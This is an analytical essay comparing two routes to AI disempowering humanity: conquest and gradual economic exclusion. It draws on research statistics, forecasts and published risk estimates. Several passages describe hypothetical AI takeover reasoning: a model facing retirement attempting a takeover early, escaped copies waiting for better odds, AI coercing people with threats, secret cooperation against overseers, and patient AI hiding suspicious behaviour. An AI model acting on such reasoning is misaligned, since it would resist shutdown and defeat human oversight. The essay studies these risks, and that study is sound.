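AI systems that outpaced people would not have to do anything to them. The systems would grow until nothing people could build would matter, and they might want to grow that much for other reasons. People would keep their property and even their AI projects, but those projects would no longer give them leverage.

### The hard case of chip factories

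Suppose AI systems sent robots to occupy every advanced chip factory, paid the owners the full market price and injured nobody. Most people never owned a factory, and might notice only that new phones had become more expensive. This would still be conquest by the test of force, because the owners could not refuse and the robots would have fought anyone who tried to stop them. People would lose very little wealth, but they could no longer build a system to defend themselves, and so would have much less leverage in any later bargain.

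If AI systems bought the chip factories on the open market over 20 years and then declined to make chips for people, this would exclude people from building AI as completely as seizing the factories would. The main difference is that people could have stopped the sales while they still owned the factories.

A ban by law is harder to classify. Governments already restrict who may hold enriched uranium, and such rules, like taxes, are not conquest as long as voters can replace the government. Voters might want to ban powerful new AI for their own safety, and existing AI systems would benefit without having threatened anyone. If AI systems had threatened to attack unless the government passed the ban, the ban would be conquest, even though human police enforced it.

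### Who does AI research in late 2026

The second premise treats people as the likely source of new rivals, but AI already does a growing share of AI research. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that in August Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, collaborated with people on more than 90 percent, and did none of it fully autonomously. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) defines "leading" as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share Claude led was below 1 percent in February, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

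OpenAI has published different measures. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human work in its research organisation. The Rundown AI reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher for October. Agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Some of the improvement may be because researchers chose more suitable tasks. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

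People still choose what to work on. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. But this may be changing. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

People could still build a rival AI system without AI's help, but more slowly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Even if it explained all of the increase, researchers who lost their AI agents would still make progress at about half the present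 speed. The estimate is uncertain, and the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

People would be less likely to make a new rival if AI made research 100 times as fast. Working alone, they would need a century to do what AI systems could do in a year. Existing systems could exclude them simply by declining to help them catch up. Other AI systems would be more likely to make a new rival. For instance, one bloc might secretly design a successor, or a copy might break away from its owner.

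A limit that applied only to people would then miss most of the danger, so the AI powers would also have to limit one another. They would need inspections, which companies are beginning to accept in a modest form. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. A general limit would be better for people than one aimed only at them, because it would also shut out minor AI systems, which would then share people's interest in fair rules. But the largest AI powers might still write the rules so that only they could qualify for a licence to build new systems.

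### Why the motive should fade

AI systems have most reason to fear human builders at the start, when people own the chips and run the companies that are about to build the next models. Those models may replace the existing ones within months. Monitoring also takes many resources at this stage. But war would badly harm AI systems, because they still depend on power stations and factories that people operate. The danger of war may therefore be greatest somewhat later, when AI systems could win but could not yet make people harmless by easier means.

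That period might be short. In the 2023 discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter estimated that AI would go from doing 20 percent of AI research to doing all of it in slightly more than three years. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, the three years can't be counted from Anthropic's 26 percent, because that figure covers work that people still supervise.

The motive should weaken even if the balance lasts. If A, B and C grow a thousandfold, a newcomer needs 25,000 units instead of 25 to tip the balance. People whose supply of chips and electricity has not grown much would have almost no chance of building such a system.

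This forecast would be wrong if it became possible to build a dangerous AI system on a home computer. Billions of people could then create rivals, and removing chip factories would not prevent it. It would also be wrong if attack became so much easier than defence that a weak newcomer could disable the data centres of much stronger systems. In either case, the existing systems would have a lasting reason to restrict people, and probably each other as well.

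The motive would also last longer if AI research continued to depend on human ideas. A sign of this would be that the share of research led by AI stopped rising for several years, or that progress slowed sharply whenever human researchers left. If powerful AI systems restricted people but let minor AI systems build whatever they liked, fear of new rivals would not explain the restrictions well.

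## Which of the two routes is more likely

AI systems would have the most reason to fear people early on, while exclusion could take decades. The more likely route may therefore differ between the next few years and the rest of the century.

### What each route requires

| | Conquest | Exclusion without conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | At least one AI system decides to take what people hold | Nobody has to intend it |
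| Coordination among AI systems | The attacker needs allies, or rivals that stand aside | None |
| Speed | Easiest if AI systems become much stronger before people can respond | Possible at any speed |
| People's power to hurt AI systems | A reason to attack, but also an obstacle | People must not use it, or must fail when they do |
| Time | Days to years | Years to decades without a major interruption |

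Exclusion requires much less of AI systems than conquest does, and competition makes it hard for any one company or country to stop exclusion. But unlike conquest, exclusion needs a long period of peace.

Counting the transitions in each route can't settle which is more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sudden catastrophe as six transitions, starting with a dangerous AI process and ending with a failure to recover. They describe permanent disempowerment as only three, in which handing authority to AI erodes people's say, then removes any realistic way of restoring it, and so becomes permanent. If every transition had an 80 percent chance, the catastrophe would have a 26 percent chance and disempowerment a 51 percent chance. But splitting the erosion of people's say into five transitions, each also with an 80 percent chance, would reverse the ranking. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to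 estimate a probability and argue that each transition needs its own evidence.

Speed can mean how fast AI improves or how fast people adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even forecasts of very early AGI may be compatible with gradual progress, in which AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. If businesses adopt each improvement quickly, the economy can change enormously without a sudden jump in ability, which makes exclusion more likely. Conquest is more likely if ability jumps while adoption lags, because AI systems may then become strong enough to threaten people who still own and run nearly everything.

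### A tree of four questions

The following questions separate the main possibilities.

1. Does a balance of power form among many AI systems? If not, one system or a small group of people may end up in control, and everyone else's future depends on what the winner wants.
2. If a balance forms, do people still direct the strongest AI systems? If they do, the balance is between human organisations. Companies and states might still leave most people without influence, but AI systems would not be conquering anyone for their own ends.
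3. If people don't direct the systems, is there a time when people still threaten them but the systems can defeat people cheaply? If there is, conquest is the main danger.
4. If no such time comes, or it passes without an attack, do AI systems still need people's work? As long as they do, people can bargain. Once they don't, exclusion follows, and people's comfort depends on law, residual concern and limits on industry.

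The answers can change, so people who are safe now may not stay safe. For example, owners may lose control of systems they now direct, or a balance among systems may break down.

Many disagreements about AI risk concern only some of these questions:

| Disputed point | What it affects |
|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | Whether a balance forms, and whether people can respond in time |
| How well developers protect their models from theft | Whether rivals stay equal |
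| Whether developers can make AI systems follow instructions | Whether people still direct them |
| Whether AI systems can cooperate against people | How cheaply they can defeat people |
| Whether research and physical work still require people | Whether people keep their leverage |
| Whether AI systems care about people | Whether they attack, and how people live after exclusion |

*Why They Disagree* (2025) lists 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI. One is that people will develop advanced AI gradually, correcting it as they go, so a sudden takeover is unlikely. This is a good reason to worry less about conquest, but exclusion is also gradual, and people would approve many of the steps themselves. Another is that physical and infrastructure constraints will slow self-improving AI. That would make a sudden takeover harder and keep human work valuable for longer, so both routes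 would be less likely, at least for a while.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he thinks that if a developer built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, somebody might well steal the system or the methods for building it. A theft could keep rivals equal and help a balance form. But it would also make it harder for the original developer to slow down, and people might lose control of both copies.

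### The case for conquest first

An AI system that wanted people's property, or feared that they would build a rival to it, would gain more by attacking now than after decades of exclusion. Christiano expects that a rapid intelligence explosion would probably reach a point where people could no longer control the systems they were producing. He also thinks AI systems could, within a year, become so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with them.

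AI systems may also have a reason to hurry. A comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of forum polls from December 2025, notes that developers usually retire their models after a short time. A model that expected to be shut down in six months might attempt a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success, because it would have no chance after the shutdown. It would then probably need violence or the threat of it. A copy that had escaped its developer could wait until it had a 90 percent chance, and might by then be able to take over without violence.

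This argument applies better to the years before a balance than to the balance itself. Independent AI powers have no owners who can retire them, so they can be patient with people, though they might still hurry to keep up with each other.

The main weakness in the case for early conquest is that a war would also harm AI systems most while they still depended on people. In the 2023 discussion of Soares's essay, Christiano suggested that weak AI systems might make threats to get people to back down, and carry out some of those threats. Such coercion seems more plausible than an immediate war against all of humanity, and it would be conquest even if most people survived.

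### The case for exclusion first

Exclusion can begin while AI systems are still obedient and much too weak to conquer anyone. Each step benefits somebody, such as an employer who saves on wages, and nobody has to know where the steps lead. This is the main reason to expect exclusion before conquest, and it holds even if developers succeed in making AI follow instructions.

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, expects a version of this to be deadlier than an early loss of control. He divides the economy in two. The machine economy, which includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, can build and maintain machines. The human economy, which includes health care, farming, education and entertainment, serves people. As in his story of the production web, the machine economy could eventually run without people while the human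 economy shrinks, until pollution, shortages or armed conflict kill everyone.

Critch thinks people would let this happen partly because of successionism, his term for accepting that machines will replace humanity. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the process, and to gain power from it until they die too. The reasons he lists range from selfishness and short-term thinking to anger at humanity and love for an AI partner. He says he has talked to hundreds of colleagues in AI, and he thinks more than 1 percent of developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel all right about causing human extinction for other goals. This is one person's impression of one profession, so it is weak evidence about who will run the economy in the 2030s. But people can lose their influence without anyone accepting extinction, as long as buyers keep choosing the cheaper supplier.

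Two commenters on the same essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, objected to Critch's forecast. One argued that any technology able to run an economy without people could also kill them quickly, leaving no time for a slow decline. Critch agreed that loss of control would be the more likely cause if everyone died within about a decade, but he forecast a slow decline ending between 2040 and 2050. The other commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, and that a slow process would give them years to recognise the danger with the help of AI advisers.

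The second objection is strong against a slide all the way to extinction. It is weaker against exclusion that leaves people comfortable, because people who are getting richer may not agree that anything is wrong until they have lost the power to change it.

### The case for neither

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but never became independent powers. It rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. If AI likewise stays under human direction, some people might still conquer or exclude others, but a balance of AI systems would not.

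In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study what limits AI's effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform institutions, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm from AI, instead of relying mainly on making AI safe.

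If they are right, people will have more time to notice problems, strengthen laws and take back decisions they should not have handed over. Kapoor and colleagues also have evidence that people are still needed. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but when they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If this gap lasts, AI systems will still need people to choose research questions and judge the answers.

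Slow institutions protect people best in industries that serve people, and Critch expects those industries to shrink. Medicine, for example, has to go through slow clinical trials because it treats people. A factory that makes chips for AI systems doesn't need such trials, but it does need land, a power connection and permission to build. A government can refuse all three, though one that fears a rival may decide to grant them faster.

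Reform can also reduce people's role. Replacing part of a clinical trial with a simulation might save many lives while leaving fewer decisions to doctors. This is no reason to keep slow trials, but a society that speeds up its institutions needs to choose which decisions people will still make. Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that exclusion will come quickly or automatically. They argue mainly that institutions can adapt before independent AI powers exist, so they do not explain how people would fare if such powers did emerge.

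### How one route turns into the other

Exclusion reduces both what AI systems could gain by conquering people and what conquest would cost. It makes conquest more tempting if the cost falls faster than the gain. In an invented example, people hold 100 units of wealth, measured relative to the size of the economy, and their holdings halve every ten years. Defeating them would cost AI systems 200 units at first, but this cost halves every five years.

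| Year | What people hold | Cost of defeating them | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

An attacker would gain most in year 20, when people have lost most of their defences but still own a quarter of what they started with. If rivals would make the attacker lose another 10 units, an attack is worthwhile only between about year 15 and year 29. If they would make it lose more than 12.5, an attack is never worthwhile. The same is true if people's defences last longer than their wealth, for example if their holdings halve every five years and the attacker's losses from defeating them halve every ten. People who expect to lose influence therefore have reason to give up their off-switches and armies last. Even when an attack would be worthwhile, AI systems may prefer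 to get what they want by threatening one.

Resistance could also start a conflict, as Jedlička argues. In a balance, an AI system facing an uprising would have to worry about its rivals too. Among the three powers with 40, 30 and 30 units of strength, if one of the weaker two lost more than 20 units in an uprising, the two together would have less than 40, and the strongest could attack them. Each of the weaker powers would therefore have a reason to suppress an uprising quickly and harshly, even if the rebels could never win alone.

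A peaceful period can also end without people doing anything. If the strongest of the three powers outgrew the other two combined, those two could no longer punish it for seizing people's land. Or two evenly matched systems on the verge of fighting might each seize people's power stations to improve their chances. People who had already been excluded would have little to offer an ally and little strength to resist.

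Conquest can also come before exclusion. AI systems might use force once, to take over chip factories and off-switches, and then trade peacefully with people for decades. In that time people could get richer while their share of the economy shrank. Historians who looked only at those decades might conclude that there had been no conquest.

Exclusion stays peaceful only if conquest does not happen in any year. If the chance of conquest were 5 percent a year, it would reach 79 percent over 30 years. If the chance started at 5 percent and halved every year, the total chance would be only about 10 percent, however long the balance lasted. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it matters how quickly the motive for conquest fades. A balance that lasts a long time while people remain rich and weak gives AI systems many opportunities for conquest. If people soon have little worth taking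 and pose no danger, exclusion is the more likely outcome, and most of the risk of conquest falls in the short period before that.

### Published estimates

Most published probabilities concern extinction, mass death or takeover, not whether conquest or exclusion is more likely. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50 percent. That figure includes deaths from industrial damage and from wars between AI systems, so it isn't an estimate of conquest. Another commenter there gave a 50 percent chance that misaligned AI systems would kill more than 99 percent of people after taking over and, if they did, a two in three chance that they would kill everyone. The commenter later lowered both estimates.

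Christiano's recent warnings are about the takeover itself. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people who want to stop them, including the US president, are powerless. He considers this "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop their work on algorithms immediately.

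The one-year and three-year figures are compatible, although they imply different yearly risks. A steady risk of 10 percent a year compounds to 27 percent over three years, while a 50 percent risk over three years corresponds to about 21 percent a year. The 50 percent figure assumes development at full speed, and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

His definition covers any way of losing control, with or without force. But three years would leave little time for exclusion to happen, and the rapid intelligence explosion he fears is closer to the conditions for conquest. In 2019 he put more emphasis on slow change. According to Kulveit and colleagues, he argued then that sudden disempowerment was unlikely, and that machine learning could instead cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by helping people pursue whatever is easy to measure.

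In Critch's 2024 forecast, the gradual route is more likely than the sudden one. He gave a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and an additional 50 percent chance that they would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out that way, for a total of 85 percent. This leaves a 65 percent chance of avoiding the first outcome, and if people did avoid it, the chance of the second would be 50/65, or about 77 percent. Critch placed most of the sudden risk before 2030 and most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040.

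Neither of Critch's categories exactly matches conquest or exclusion. People could lose control of an AI system that kills them by accident. His gradual route may end in armed conflict, and because it leads to extinction, it leaves out futures in which people live comfortably without influence.

Barnett thinks extinction is much less likely. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent if transformative AI (AI with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution) arrives this century. He also thinks people will very likely trade at some point with AI systems that don't fully share their values.

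The best-known survey combines the two routes in one question. In 2023, researchers asked AI experts how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. When organisers asked the audience a similar question before a public event at Harvard, the mean was 50.5 percent. That audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

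| Estimate | Date | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: billions of people die | 2023 | AI systems take over | About 50% |
| AI researchers: extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 2023 | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Critch: extinction after early loss of control | 2024 | None | About 35% |
| Critch: extinction after gradually ceding control | 2024 | None | About 50% |
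| Barnett: misaligned AI directly causes extinction | 2025 or later | Transformative AI arrives this century | About 5% |
| Christiano: AI takeover within one year | November 2026 | None | About 10% |
| Christiano: AI takeover within three years | November 2026 | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |

These figures shouldn't be averaged because they are for different outcomes under different conditions. Christiano's 50 percent from 2023 is an estimate of the probability that billions of people die if AI systems have already taken over, while Barnett's 5 percent is an estimate of the probability of human extinction if transformative AI exists.

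Multiplying can be just as misleading. Half of a 50 percent chance is 25 percent, which might look like Christiano's estimate of the chance that a takeover will kill billions of people within three years. But the two figures were given three years apart, and a takeover in the near future might involve weaker AI systems than the ones he had in mind in 2023, when he thought weak systems were more likely to kill people in order to win.

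People also use the word "doom" differently. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered one of the *Quick polls on AGI doom* did not count disempowerment as doom. Under that definition, someone certain that people would peacefully lose all influence could put the probability of doom at zero. A participant in a 2023 online discussion put the chance of a sudden takeover that quickly kills everyone in the single digits, but gave a higher figure for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The two answers are consistent, but a survey that recorded only one of them would misrepresent that person's expectations.

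### Observations that would favour each route

Job losses and rising test scores would be weak evidence of which route people are on, because we would expect both on either route. The following observations would be more useful.

Conquest would become more likely if:

- AI systems from different developers secretly cooperated against the people overseeing them, or copied themselves onto machines that people could not shut down.
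- AI systems gained control of weapons and robots much faster than they took over ordinary work.
- AI improved enormously within a few months, while people still owned most of the chips and power stations.

Exclusion would become more likely if:

- Mining, construction and manufacturing grew much faster than health care, education and other industries that serve people, and sold more and more of their output to each other.
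- AI systems built up money that neither their owners nor courts could recover.
- People kept the legal right to overrule AI systems but used it less often, or found that the economy stopped working when they did.

It would become more likely that neither route will happen if companies regularly took decisions back from AI without losing business, or if governments shut down dangerous systems and rival countries did the same. It would also become more likely if AI kept failing tests of open-ended research for many years while improving at other tasks, because people would probably remain necessary.

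A hurried AI system might attempt a takeover and fail, which would clearly warn people, but a patient one would avoid suspicious behavior until it was likely to win. A few years without warning signs would therefore be only weak evidence against conquest. Exclusion is harder to hide because it shows up in company accounts and tax records, but people have to decide in advance how much lost influence they would treat as an emergency.
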